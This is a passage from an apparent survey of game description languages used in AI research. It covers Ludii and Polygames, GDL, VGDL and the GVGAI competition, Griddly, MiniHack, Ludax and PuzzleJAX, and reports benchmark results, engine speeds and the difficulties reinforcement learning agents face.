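This is a procedure for finding the legal moves in one position by looking for the empty cells and allowing a piece on any of them. A human can easily infer that a board with 121 cells has 121 possible moves, but only by knowing that another line sets the size of the board, that nothing can change that size during play, and that no other rule adds a different kind of move. Soemers and colleagues see no general way to automate this inference without a formal definition of Ludii's many hundreds of keywords. Recording the moves from random games would not guarantee a complete list either, because some moves may be legal only in rare positions.

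### When different moves share an output

In *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* (2021), Soemers, Mella and colleagues connected Ludii to Polygames, a framework for training AlphaZero-style players. They wrote one procedure that builds approximate network inputs and outputs for any supported Ludii game.

The procedure places the board on a grid and gives each cell a set of outputs. If moves only involve placing a piece, each cell needs one output, with extra ones for passing and swapping sides. If pieces move around, the procedure also uses the horizontal and vertical distances between the starting cell and the destination. Distances beyond three count as three, so each has seven possible values, from −3 to 3, and each destination needs 7 × 7 = 49 outputs. Games with stacks of pieces need nine times as many, because the procedure also distinguishes which levels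 of a stack move.

This does not distinguish all moves. In Fanorona, a player who moves a piece can sometimes choose in which direction to capture. The two choices have the same start and destination, so they share one output. Soemers and colleagues call such moves *aliased*.

The network must give aliased moves the same probability, even if one wins the game and the other loses it. The search in Polygames keeps them as separate branches, so it can still find the better move, but the network cannot store the difference. Suppose that 300 of the search's 400 visits go to one capture and 60 to another that shares its output. Training adds these together and uses 360/400 = 90% as the target probability for the shared output. In the next game, the search again starts with the same probability for both captures. An agent that chose moves from the network's outputs alone, without search, could never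 learn which capture to make. Some other frameworks, such as OpenSpiel, would not allow the search to separate aliased moves in this way, because their search also needs a unique number for every action in advance.

Soemers and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 15 games for 20 hours, using eight GPUs and 80 processor cores. Each trained player then played 300 games against an ordinary UCT player, with 40 search iterations per move compared with its opponent's 800. The table shows some of the results.

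| Game | Notable feature | Games won by the trained player |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | Players only place pieces | 100% |
| Surakarta | Loops around the board allow unusual moves | 100% |
| Yavalath | Four in a row wins, but three in a row loses | 97% |
| Feed the Ducks | A move affects the whole board | 83% |
| Connect6 | None listed | 76% |
| Fanorona | Aliased captures | 50% |
| Lasca | Pieces form stacks | 3.5% |

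The trained players won more than 90% of their games against plain UCT in 11 of the 15 cases, so one general procedure was often good enough to beat it. But plain UCT is weak compared with a specialised program, and the experiment was not designed to reach expert strength. Soemers and colleagues suggest that aliasing may explain the result in Fanorona, but they did not test this by giving the two captures separate outputs. Even a 50% win rate is respectable against an opponent with 20 times as many iterations. Lasca's network had about 5.5 million parameters, compared with around 200,000 for most of the others, and may have been too large to train in the time available.

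Polygames could not handle many Ludii games. It did not support hidden information or simultaneous moves, and standard networks need a board of fixed size, which rules out games where the playing area grows. Taikyoku Shogi, with a 36 × 36 board and 209 types of piece, causes memory problems.

### Learning without a policy

Another solution is to remove the policy from the network. In *Fast and Knowledge-Free Deep Learning for General Game Playing (Student Abstract)*, Maras, Kępa and colleagues (2023) trained networks that estimate only the value of a position and used them in an ordinary UCT search. The search gets the legal moves in each position from the game, so the method doesn't need a list of every possible move. Their games came from Regular Boardgames, a system that describes rules with regular expressions.

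They also gave the network no information about which cells are neighbours. Instead of the usual convolutional layers, they used attention, which lets a network learn which parts of its input are related. The resulting players won 75% of games on average against plain UCT when both sides had 600 search iterations per move, and 47% when UCT had ten times as many.

The trained players did much worse on large boards. In Hex, their win rate against UCT with equal iterations fell from 83% on a 5 × 5 board to 10% on a 9 × 9 board. One reason may be that they lack a policy to guide which of the many moves the search tries first. But Maras and colleagues also limited data collection to two hours per game, and did not test a version with a policy. Equal iterations also give the trained players an advantage, because random games in this system run much faster than the network, so plain UCT could complete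 more iterations in the same time.

Maras and colleagues mention a third approach, splitting each move into smaller decisions. On a chessboard, choosing a piece and then a destination requires two choices among 64 squares instead of one among 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs. However, splitting a move may lose useful information about the move as a whole.

### Deep RL in GDL games

GDL made the action space easy to find, but it does not identify the board, which posed a different problem for neural networks. Goldwaser and Thielscher's Generalised AlphaZero worked without that information. It converted each game's rules into a fixed network of true-or-false statements and logical operations, then fed all of that network's values into an ordinary neural network. It set the layer sizes automatically and gave each player separate outputs, so it could handle cooperative games and games with more than two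 players.

Generalised AlphaZero won 49 or 50 of 50 games against UCT in Breakthrough after about ten hours of training, with two seconds per move for each side. It won about 70% of games in Connect-4. In Babel, where three players build a tower together, teams of UCT players did better. Goldwaser and Thielscher suggest that identical UCT players tended to make matching moves, which happened to work well.

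*A Convolutional Neural Network Approach to General Game Playing* (Wang, Zhang and Jiang, 2023) describes a program that infers the board layout from the wording of a game's rules. The program looks for numbers in facts such as `cell(1, 2, x)` and treats them as coordinates, which allows it to use convolutional layers, as DQN does. It won 95% of its Connect-4 games against UCT and achieved a perfect score in Babel. But the method depends on how the rules are written, so someone must first rewrite a chess description that labels columns with letters.

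These results show that deep RL can work with games written in description languages, but the experiments differ from most of those on Atari or the Control Suite. All the successful players use the game as a forward model. They also train a new network for each game, which takes too many hours for the General Game Playing competition. Goldwaser and Thielscher expected faster hardware and parallel training to help, but argued that researchers should not let the competition's time limits define what counts as a general game player.

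## The Video Game Description Language and the GVGAI competition

The Video Game Description Language (VGDL) is a much closer counterpart to ALE than GDL, PDDL or Ludii, because it describes two-dimensional arcade games like those on the Atari 2600. People use the other three languages to write board games or planning problems, which are so different from Atari games that few researchers would choose between the two. The first VGDL papers appeared in 2013, the same year as the ALE paper, so researchers who wanted a varied set of arcade games could emulate old ones or write new ones in a language made for the purpose.

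### From a seminar to a working language

In May 2012, researchers in AI and games met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. One group discussed extending the General Game Playing competition to video games and published its report as *General video game playing* (2013). Another group planned a language for writing the games. *Towards a Video Game Description Language* (Ebner, Levine and colleagues, 2013) explains that GDL was unsuitable because video games often involve chance, many characters act at once, and objects can move continuously and collide. The group knew of no description language that could faithfully represent even simple Atari 2600 games, with features such as the frog in *Frogger* riding on a floating log.

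The Video Game Description Language was intended to be easy for people to read and to let programs generate new games. Its designers also decided that, unlike in General Game Playing, the programs playing the games would not see the descriptions and would have to discover the rules for themselves.

Tom Schaul, a member of the group, wrote the first interpreter in Python. Pygame's *A video game description language (VGDL)* (2012) dates the first release to 26 June 2012, less than seven weeks after the seminar and shortly before the ALE preprint. In *A Video Game Description Language for Model-based or Interactive Learning* (2013), Schaul names ALE as an inspiration and presents simplified versions of *Pac-Man*, *Super Mario*, *Lunar Lander* and other games, none longer than 40 lines.

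Naddaf had thought *Space Invaders* would take too much work to define in the formal languages of the time. Ebner and colleagues did it in 26 lines of VGDL, because the language has built-in terms for missiles and for enemies that drop bombs. But their version had no scoring and left out the original's flying saucer. VGDL made it easy to describe an approximation of an arcade game, whereas an emulator runs the original game.

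### A complete game in VGDL

A VGDL game consists of objects, called *sprites*, and rules for what happens when two of them collide. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes into holes. The description below follows one that Johansen, Pichlmair and Risi, in *Video Game Description Language Environment for Unity Machine Learning Agents*, give in full, with new comments after the `#` signs:

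```
BasicGame
    SpriteSet
        hole   > Immovable            # never moves
        avatar > MovingAvatar         # the player's character
        box    > Passive              # moves only if pushed
    InteractionSet
        avatar wall > stepBack        # players cannot enter walls
        box avatar  > bounceForward   # walking into a box pushes it
        box wall    > undoAll         # cancels a push into a wall
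        box box     > undoAll         # cancels a push into a box
        box hole    > killSprite      # the hole swallows the box
    TerminationSet
        SpriteCounter stype=box limit=0 win=True   # no boxes left
    LevelMapping
        0 > hole
        1 > box
```

The level is a separate text file in which each character stands for one cell. Here is a small one:

```
wwwwwwww
w  0   w
w      w
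w  1  Aw
w      w
wwwwwwww
```

The *sprite set* lists the objects and gives each a type from VGDL's library. The *level mapping* links characters in the level file to sprites. It can leave out `w` for walls and `A` for the avatar because VGDL defines these by default.

Each line of the *interaction set* names two sprites and the effect of a collision between them. *Planning from Video Game Descriptions* (Vellido, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2021) explains that the second sprite causes the effect and the first undergoes it, so in `box avatar > bounceForward` the box moves. The *termination set* defines when the game ends, in this case when no boxes remain.

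The quickest solution to this level takes six moves: down, left three times, and up twice. The first upward move takes the avatar into the box's cell, which pushes the box up by one. The second pushes the box into the hole, where `killSprite` removes it, and the player wins. A player who keeps walking left from the start pushes the box against the left wall. The avatar cannot then get behind the box to push it back, so the level can no longer be won.

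Changing a single line can produce a different game, as these examples show.

| Original line | New line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `box hole > killSprite` | `box hole > killSprite scoreChange=1` | The player earns a point for each box |
| `box box > undoAll` | `box box > killBoth` | Two boxes that collide destroy each other, so a player can clear them in pairs without using the holes |
| `box hole > killSprite` | `hole box > killSprite` | The box fills the hole and stays on the board, so the player can never win |

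The first change matters most for reinforcement learning. The original description awards no points, so an agent that used the score as its reward would learn nothing, even from winning. Schaul's paper listed a finer scoring system as future work, and the competition's version of VGDL has the `scoreChange` setting. The last change shows how easily an author can break a game. To repair the game, the author would have to change the termination set to count holes instead of boxes.

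Perez-Liebana, in *VGDL and the GVGAI Framework*, writes that researchers can make variants like these within minutes, whereas some changes to an ALE game may be impossible. Other programs can also read the rules. Vellido and colleagues wrote a compiler that turns VGDL games into PDDL so that standard planners can play them. The compiled rules leave out randomness, and the agent makes a new plan whenever the game stops matching its current plan.

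VGDL requires every game to have a character for the player to control, which makes *Tetris* awkward to write. Until 2017, the competition's version of the language supported only movement on a grid. Perez-Liebana also admits that it is hard to write VGDL games that are truly fun for people. This is a weakness compared with ALE, whose designers chose commercial games partly because people had found them interesting.

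### A competition with unseen games

The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition began in 2014. Togelius, one of its organisers, explains the reasoning behind it in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016). He calls ALE an excellent benchmark but objects that its games are limited in number and known to everyone. Researchers can therefore tailor a whole system to these games, even if they train a new network for each one.

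The organisers had seen this happen in competitions based on a single game. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a car-racing contest that ran for more than five years. The cars got faster, but their programs relied more and more on engineering specific to that game. For GVGAI, the organisers decided to test every entry on games its author had never seen.

Bellemare and colleagues had also wanted to stop researchers from favouring their own algorithms, so they used games that outsiders had written. GVGAI instead kept its test games secret. This prevents entrants from tuning a program to those games, but it doesn't prevent the organisers from preferring certain kinds of game.

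Most editions worked as follows:

- **Games.** The organisers grouped games into sets of ten, with five levels per game. Entrants could study the public sets and try their programs on a hidden validation set. The final ranking used another hidden set. Afterwards, the organisers published the validation games, used the old test set for validation and wrote ten new games.
- **Information.** A program received the score, the avatar's position, the positions of other visible sprites and a record of past collisions. It saw a number for each type of sprite, but not its name or the rules.
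- **Actions.** Each game used some or all of the same six actions: up, down, left, right, "use" (such as firing a weapon) and doing nothing.
- **Time.** A program had one second to prepare and 40 milliseconds to choose each action. If it took between 40 and 50 milliseconds, its character did nothing on that turn. If it took longer, the organisers disqualified it.
- **Ranking.** The best program on each game got 25 points, the second 18, the third 15 and so on, as in motor racing. The number of wins decided the order, with the score as a tie-breaker.

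The common set of actions avoids the difficulty that Ludii and PDDL caused for neural networks. A network with six outputs can play any of these games, just as one with 18 outputs can play any game in ALE. The action space therefore can't explain why few RL researchers used GVGAI.

Programs in the *planning* tracks had a forward model, while those in the *learning* track could only play the game repeatedly and learn from the results. The organisers had rewritten Schaul's interpreter in Java to give planning programs a fast forward model. The use of Java later caused trouble for machine learning researchers, who mostly work in Python.

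### Many planners, few learners

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues, 2018) reports that entrants had submitted more than 200 programs to the planning tracks by early 2018. The table gives the number of entries in each edition up to 2018, based on the organisers' two accounts.

| Track | Entries in each edition |
|---|---|
| Planning, one player | 14, 47, 48, 50, 19, 24, 25, 10 |
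| Planning, two players | 8, 8, 12, 14 |
| Learning | 4, 2 |
| Level generation | 4, 1, 6 |
| Rule generation | 0, 0 |

OLETS, which won the first planning competition, used a variant of Monte Carlo tree search and won 51% of its games. Its search tree records sequences of actions instead of game states, which suits games with random events because the same actions can lead to different states. YOLOBOT, which won several later editions, searches for a complete solution if a game involves no chance and otherwise uses tree search.

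YOLOBOT won 64% of its games in one 2015 edition and about 42% in editions in 2016 and 2017. The test games were different each time, so the drop doesn't show that YOLOBOT got worse. New games prevent tuning but make it hard to measure progress from year to year. In ALE, by contrast, researchers can compare a new *Breakout* score with one from 2015 if the settings match.

The games were difficult even when programs had much more time to choose a move. Perez-Liebana and colleagues cite an experiment by Mark Nelson, who gave a standard tree-search program up to 30 times as much time for each move. Its results improved only slightly, mostly because it lost less often.

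The learning track, which started in 2017, had very different conditions from ALE research. A program had five minutes to learn three levels of a game, and the organisers then tested it on the other two. Only the program's computing time counted towards the five minutes. If it used the full 40 milliseconds for every action, it could make 300 / 0.04 = 7,500 decisions, enough for fewer than four games at the maximum length of 2,000 steps. Faster programs could make more decisions, but DQN had made 50 million on each Atari game in 2015.

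There were only four entries, most of them simple. The winner used a basic form of Q-learning, with a target like DQN's but no deep network. A version of YOLOBOT also entered. It had no forward model, so it had to replace tree search with a rule for moving towards a chosen object, and it did badly.

The tracks for generating content made the most direct use of VGDL, since a program could write new rules or levels as text. Khalifa, Green and colleagues (2017), in *General Video Game Rule Generation*, describe a task in which the sprites and level stay fixed and a program has to write the interaction and termination sets. One of their sample generators looks for games that reward skill. It tests each candidate with a strong player, a weaker one and one that moves at random, and computes

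(*O*ₛₜᵣₒₙ𝓰 − *O*ᵥᵥₑₐₖ) × (*O*ᵥᵥₑₐₖ − *O*ᵣₐₙ𝒹ₒₘ)

where each *O* is 0.9 times the player's win rate plus a small contribution from its score. Suppose the scores are equal, and the players win three, two and none of their three games. The result is (0.9 × 1/3) × (0.9 × 2/3) = 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If all three players always win, it is 0. Nobody entered this track in 2017 or 2018, so the ability to change rules was not enough to attract participants, even within the games community.

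### Connecting GVGAI to Gym

Torrado and colleagues, three of whom were competition organisers, acknowledged that GVGAI had been worse than ALE for testing learning agents. They suspected that infrastructure problems had contributed to the weak entries in 2017. They therefore connected the framework to the Gym interface so that researchers could use existing RL code with it.

They then tested three algorithms from OpenAI's public collection:

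- DQN;
- Prioritized Dueling DQN, which replays surprising experiences more often and estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action;
- A2C, a version of A3C in which the parallel copies update together.

Torrado and colleagues trained each algorithm on eight games for one million frames per game, with nearly the same network as in the Atari experiments. For A2C, 12 copies shared the million frames, about 83,000 each. Because training was short, the researchers also made DQN start learning sooner and update its target network more often.

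They compared the learners' results with an earlier study's results for three kinds of planner: Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a genetic algorithm and Iterated Width. The genetic algorithm evolves sequences of actions and tests them in the forward model. Iterated Width searches possible futures and discards any state that doesn't contain something new, such as a sprite in a new position. The table shows the scores.

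| Game | A2C | DQN | Prioritized Dueling DQN | MCTS | Genetic | Iterated Width | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frogs* | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| *Seaquest* | 1,200 | 600 | 800 | 638.2 | 435 | 224.6 | 17.2 |
| *Aliens* | 77 | 75 | 74 | 72.6 | 80.4 | 80.2 | 52 |
| *Boulder Dash* | 15.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 16.4 | 3.4 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| *Missile Command* | 5 | 5 | 8 | −3 | 2.6 | 6.8 | −2.2 |
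| *Superman* | 800 | 500 | 0 | 6,699 | 157 | 130.2 | 4 |
| *Wait for Breakfast* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Zelda* | 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 7.6 | −5.2 |

Torrado and colleagues say that the learners and planners are not directly comparable. The learners had trained for hours on each game but had no forward model, while the planners had a forward model but no training. The table also favours the planners because it uses the best version of each kind of planner. Still, a learner had the highest score in *Missile Command* and *Seaquest*, and all three learners matched the best planners in *Wait for Breakfast*, where the player must sit at the right table until a waiter brings food.

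In *Frogs*, a version of *Frogger*, the genetic algorithm and Iterated Width won every time, and the learners never won. Torrado and colleagues attribute this to the reward, a single point for reaching the goal. A planner can find the goal if it looks far enough ahead, whereas a learner gets no sign that it is making progress. (The random player's score of −2 suggests that the earlier study also deducted points for losing, so the scores may not be fully comparable.)

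They contrast *Frogs* with *Freeway*, a similar Atari game that learning agents play well, and say incorrectly that *Freeway* awards points for each lane. It awards them only for crossing the whole road. A more likely explanation for the agents' better results in *Freeway* is that cars kill the frog but only knock the chicken in *Freeway* back. Agents that do well in *Freeway* have also usually trained for much longer.

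A2C did best in *Seaquest*, where the player shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for air. It scored 1,200, almost twice the best planner's score. It is less clear what A2C had learned, because Torrado and colleagues write in one place that none of the learners seemed to chase the divers, and in another that they easily learned the game's sequence of tasks. The scores varied a lot during training, and the results in general depended so much on the starting conditions that the team recommended running each experiment several times.

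### Advantages and drawbacks compared with ALE

Torrado and colleagues argued that GVGAI had several advantages over ALE. It had more than 160 games, over twice as many by their count, and the organisers added more each year. Researchers could write games to test a particular ability, change how a game awards points, include real randomness, and use several levels to check whether an agent had learned anything general. The engine also had a forward model.

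ALE already had some of these advantages, since it could serve as a forward model and sticky actions had added randomness. The ability to write and edit games was a difference, but the 2018 experiment didn't use it. The agents trained on the first level of eight existing games, with the rules unchanged, much as they would have on Atari games.

The team acknowledged that training was a few times slower than on Atari, because the engine ran in Java and exchanged data with the Python learning code through a local network port. This is a serious drawback when an experiment needs millions of frames. Johansen and colleagues later rebuilt VGDL inside the Unity game engine, but training with eight copies of *Zelda* on a laptop still took about an hour per 100,000 steps, including the time spent on learning.

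The games were also unfamiliar. Most had not been designed with human players in mind, and some were hard for people to play. Readers who know the Atari games have little intuition about a score in *Wait for Breakfast*. Even the games based on Atari titles had different rules and scoring, so researchers could not compare their scores directly with those from the originals.

### What became of the learning track

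The organisers adopted the Gym connection for the 2018 learning track and relaxed the rules by publishing the three games in advance, with two levels of each for training, and letting entrants train for as long as they liked. Only one group, from the Frankfurt University of Applied Sciences, took part. Its two entries finished just ahead of an agent that moved at random.

The organisers also ran DQN as a sample agent. In the first game, it scored 61.5 on a secret level that closely resembled one of its training levels, but −1 and 0.3 on the other two secret levels. OLETS, which had a forward model, scored 41.7, 48.6 and 3.1 on the same levels. DQN could not play the third game because the levels had different screen sizes and its network needed images of a fixed size. The Gym interface made it easier to connect an agent to GVGAI, but the games were still not suitable for standard RL code.

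Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* that the two 2019 editions of the learning track attracted five entries in total. The random agent came first in the second edition, although it won only 9 of its 180 games and an entry called mballa won 20, because the track now ranked programs by score before wins. They later extended the paper to cover all five years of the track.

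For 2020, the organisers made the task easier by using the same screen size for all levels of a game and creating each test level by modifying a training level or combining two. Of the five entries, only Xybb beat the random agent, winning 10 of its 180 games. Hu and colleagues describe Xybb as an example of their own method, which gives the network a close-up view around the avatar as well as a view of the whole level.

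They attribute the poor results to large differences between training and test levels and to agents' use of raw screenshots. Both explanations are plausible, since an agent that has seen only two levels has little evidence about which features of a game will stay the same. ALE researchers rarely faced this problem because they usually tested agents on the same game they had trained on. Other researchers used VGDL's editable levels to study the problem directly. A later project, GVGAI-LLM, uses the games to test language models.

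However, Hu and colleagues found that only a few papers had used the learning platform, despite the team's efforts to make it easy to use. Nobody entered the 2021 competition. The organisers ran their own learning agent alongside several planners, and OLETS, the planner that won the first competition in 2014, got the best results.

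## Description languages built for deep learning and language models

GVGAI's Java engine was slow, which gave RL researchers an obvious reason to avoid it. From 2020, several teams built description languages that run much faster. Each team also tackled another obstacle, such as the effort of inventing a rich game from scratch or the lack of a list of actions. More recently, researchers have returned to VGDL to test language models, which can read its rules as text.

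### Griddly: fast grid games in configuration files

Simon Lucas, one of GVGAI's organisers, helped create a faster alternative. *Griddly* (Bamford, Huang and Lucas, 2020) presented a C++ engine for games on a grid. Authors describe the games in YAML, a format that many programs already use for configuration files. Code editors can therefore check game descriptions for errors and suggest completions, and other programs can read or write them with existing libraries. *GriddlyJS* (2022) added an editor that runs in a web browser.

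A Griddly file has sections for the environment, the objects and the actions. This simplified rule lets the player's character walk:

```
Behaviours:
  - Src:
      Object: avatar        # the object that acts
      Commands:
        - mov: _dest        # go to the target cell
    Dst:
      Object: _empty        # only if nothing is there
```

Similar entries can specify what happens when the target cell contains a box or a key. Unlike a Ludii description, a Griddly description defines its own action space by numbering the player's actions, for instance 1 for turning left and 2 for moving forwards. It also sets whether the agent sees the whole level or only nearby cells, and whether it sees them as pictures or as a grid of labels.

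To measure speed, Bamford and colleagues rebuilt games from other platforms and ran each version with random actions for a million frames. The table gives the frames per second when the program had to draw every frame.

| Original platform | Original | Griddly version |
|---|---|---|
| GVGAI through Gym | 19 | 5,012 |
| MiniGrid | 95 | 3,799 |
| microRTS | 177 | 1,160 |
| DeepMind Lab2D, 10 × 10 level | 12,815 | 5,023 |
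| DeepMind Lab2D, 100 × 100 level | 318 | 1,936 |

Griddly was not always the fastest, but it ran one game at 5,012 frames per second, compared with 19 for GVGAI. With labels instead of pictures, it ran the same game at about 73,000. A standard Atari experiment uses 200 million frames, which would take about 122 days to simulate at GVGAI's speed and 11 hours at Griddly's speed with pictures.

Bamford and colleagues then trained agents on ten games copied from GVGAI, including two in which the agent saw only its surroundings. They used PPO, a popular algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy, and added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. DQN had been unable to handle levels of different sizes in GVGAI's 2018 competition, so the team's network averaged each feature over the whole map to produce an output of the same length for every level.

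Most levels remained unsolved after 1.28 million frames. In a simple maze game, the agent never reached the exit when it could see the whole map, but it solved some of the same mazes when it saw only the cells around it. How the engine presented objects also seemed to matter. In one version of Sokoban, agents solved three of five levels when the engine drew objects as simple shapes, and none when it drew detailed pictures or supplied labels. Since the team apparently trained only one agent in each condition, some of these differences may be due to chance.

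Faster simulation did not solve generalisation either. In another experiment, with six games, agents trained for 10 million frames on three levels of each game and then tried two new ones. They solved one of the 12 new levels.

### MiniHack: borrowing the contents of a finished game

A Griddly or VGDL author starts with an empty world and must define every way its objects affect one another. In *MiniHack the Planet*, Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues (2021) argued that this takes too much work for complex environments. They instead used *NetHack*, a dungeon game that can take players years to win for the first time. Its code already defines the interactions between more than 580 types of monster and 450 items. A wet towel, for instance, can serve as a weapon.

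*NetHack*'s developers had written a small language for describing its levels, and MiniHack turns files in that language into Gym environments. Here is one of the team's examples, with comments added:

```
$river = TERRAIN:{'L','W','I'}      # lava, water, ice
SHUFFLE:$river                      # put them in random order
LOOP [2] {                          # twice over:
    TERRAIN:randline (0,0),(10,10),5,$river[0]   # draw a river
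    MONSTER:random,random           # any monster, anywhere
}
REPLACE_TERRAIN:(0,0,10,10),'.','T',5%   # some floor becomes trees
STAIR:random,down                   # an exit in a random place
```

The file can leave much of the level random, so each episode can have a different map, and an agent cannot succeed by memorising one. But the file describes only the level. The rules of movement and combat are in *NetHack*'s own code, so a user can fill a room with lava in one line but cannot easily change what lava does. The researcher sets the goal separately, usually in Python. MiniHack therefore uses a description language for only part of each task, much as the Control Suite describes its bodies in MJCF but its rewards in Python.

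Samvelyan and colleagues used this control over levels to find where standard agents fail. With every method they tried, agents could find a key and open a door in a small room, but not in a larger one. In another task, the agent has to push boulders into a river to make a bridge. Agents got no reward in the hardest version, which adds monsters and lava.

The team also recognised that researchers hesitate to adopt a benchmark if they cannot compare their results with earlier ones. They rebuilt tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and added monsters, locked doors and lava to make them harder. The MiniHack versions test similar skills, but their scores cannot be compared directly with MiniGrid scores because the two environments work differently. A MiniGrid agent turns and walks forward, whereas a MiniHack agent moves in compass directions, and MiniHack's doors sometimes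 fail to open.

MiniHack's flexibility also makes comparison difficult, because two researchers may run the same task with different actions, observations or player characters, any of which can make the task easier. Samvelyan and colleagues asked users to keep these fixed, along with the reward and episode length, and to report the median of at least five training runs.

They estimated that MiniHack runs 16 times as fast as ALE, and that Griddly runs about ten times as fast as MiniHack in simple games. They did not know how much of Griddly's speed advantage would remain if someone added rules as complex as *NetHack*'s.

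### Ludax: board games on graphics processors

Deep learning relies on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast at performing the same operation on many numbers at once. Most simulators run on ordinary processors, so the computer must keep passing data between the two. JAX, a Python library, can compile a simulator to run thousands of games at once on the GPU. But researchers had to write such a simulator by hand for each game.

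Todd, Padula and colleagues (2025), in *Ludax*, presented a board-game language that compiles to JAX code. Dennis Soemers, one of Ludii's developers, is a co-author, and the language looks much like Ludii's. The main rules of *Connect Four* read roughly as follows, with comments added:

```
(play
    (repeat (P1 P2)                  // the players alternate
        (place "token"
            (destination
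                (and (empty)         // into an empty cell that is
                     (or (edge bottom)       // in the lowest row or
                         (adjacent (occupied) direction:up)))))))  // on a token
(end
    (if (line "token" 4) (mover win))
    (if (full_board) (draw)))
```

In Ludii's description of *Connect Four*, the player chooses one of seven columns, as a person would. In Ludax, the player chooses one of the 42 cells, and the program marks which are illegal. This is wasteful because at most seven cells are legal at any time, but the compiler can work out the number of actions from the board size and the type of move before the game begins. Ludax thus avoids the problem that made Ludii awkward for neural networks, but as a result it supports far fewer kinds of game.

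The compiler has to know the size of every list in advance because JAX requires arrays of fixed size. It translates small parts of the description, such as `line`, into JAX functions and then combines those functions into larger ones. It also prepares whatever it can before play starts. In tic-tac-toe, for example, there are eight possible lines of three. With the cells numbered from 0 to 8, the compiler can store them as a table:

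[0, 1, 2], [3, 4, 5], [6, 7, 8], [0, 3, 6], [1, 4, 7], [2, 5, 8], [0, 4, 8], [2, 4, 6]

After each move, the program looks up all 24 entries at once and checks whether any group of three belongs to the player who moved. It can check thousands of boards this way in a single operation. Ludii instead starts from the last piece placed and searches outwards in each direction.

Todd and colleagues timed random play in ten games on a workstation with one GPU. When Ludii also had to produce the fixed-size inputs and actions that a network needs, Ludax's best speed was about three times Ludii's in English draughts and about 450 times in Hex. They note that part of this advantage probably comes from Ludax's narrower range, since it covers only two-player board games without hidden information and does not yet support every kind of board.

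They also compared Ludax with PGX, a collection of games that other researchers had written directly in JAX. PGX was faster in *Connect Four* and Reversi when many games ran at once, and Ludax was faster in Hex. The team then trained an AlphaZero-style player on each version of Reversi for about 57 million frames, which took three hours on one GPU. The two players learned equally well. PGX's faster simulator shortened the training by only about 1.5%, because most of the time was spent running and updating the neural network, which took equally long in both cases.

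Todd and colleagues also took advantage of Ludax's short descriptions by asking language models to invent games. They gave each model the grammar and some examples, and asked for 100 games. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, wrote 95 games that ran without errors, 83 of which also passed an automatic test of qualities such as balance and how much skill affects the result. When the team instead assembled descriptions at random from the grammar, four ran and none passed. The test relied on matches between weak search programs, so it does not show whether people would enjoy the games.

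### PuzzleJAX: a language that designers already used

Most languages in this family came from researchers, who then had to write the games themselves. But PuzzleScript was made by Stephen Lavelle, an independent game designer, who released it in 2013 as a free tool for making puzzle games in a web browser. According to *ScriptDoctor* (2025), hundreds of designers have made thousands of games with it.

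In *PuzzleJAX*, Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025) made these games available to learning agents. They later revised the paper and added a second fast engine in C++. They collected over 26,000 game files that people had saved or shared between 2013 and 2025. Many were drafts of the same game, and keeping only the latest version of each left about 8,000. The benchmark has more than 2,500 distinct environments, compared with about 60 games in ALE and fewer than 200 in GVGAI in 2018.

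PuzzleScript has no library of ready-made effects like VGDL's `bounceForward`. Its author writes *rewrite rules*, which state what pattern to look for on the board and what to replace it with. Sokoban needs only one:

```
[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]
```

The bar separates neighbouring cells, and `>` marks an object that is trying to move towards the next cell. The left side matches a player moving towards a crate. The right side makes the crate try to move in the same direction. The engine turns this rule into four versions, one for each direction.

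After applying the rules, the engine moves each object one cell if there is room, using the author's list of which objects cannot share a cell. A crate against a wall stays where it is, and so does the player behind it. The same happens with two crates in a row, since the rule makes only the first one try to move. VGDL needed separate lines to cancel these pushes.

In the JAX version, each type of object has an array of zeros and ones that records where it is, and further arrays record which way objects are trying to move. Suppose a row has four cells, with a player in the second and a crate in the third. The player is trying to move right. In simplified form, the rule becomes these steps:

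| Array | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: players trying to move right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: crates | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: B shifted one cell left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D: A × C, where the pattern matches | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E: D shifted one cell right, crates to push right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The GPU can multiply every pair of cells on every row of every board at once, so the rule takes about as long to run for many players as for one.

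However, PuzzleScript applies the rules in order, repeating each one until it has no further effect. Designers use this to create gravity, spreading plants and other chain reactions, but a GPU cannot run the steps of a chain at the same time. The JAX engine was therefore fastest for games with few rules, while the C++ engine could compete in games with many. In the games that Earle and colleagues timed, their engines were 2 to 16 times as fast as the existing JavaScript ones.

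To check the new engines, the team solved levels in the original engine and replayed the same moves in each new one. Most games gave matching results in JAX, and more than 99% did in C++. Many of the JAX mismatches came from games that use randomness, because the JAX engine makes different random choices from the original.

### Simple search still does best in PuzzleJAX

Earle and colleagues tested several kinds of player on a small set of games. Breadth-first search solved every level in half the games but struggled in those where the player can change any cell of a grid, because the number of possible positions grows too quickly. Monte Carlo tree search did badly because its random trial games almost never solve a puzzle.

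The RL agents used PPO. Most of these games have no score, so the team calculated a reward from the winning condition. If all crates had to be on targets, for example, an agent earned reward for moving a crate nearer to a target. This worked in games with short solutions, but it often misled the agents. In *Atlas Shrank*, the player has to build stairs out of boulders to reach a door. The agent instead walked to the spot below the door and stayed there, since any detour would have increased its distance from the door.

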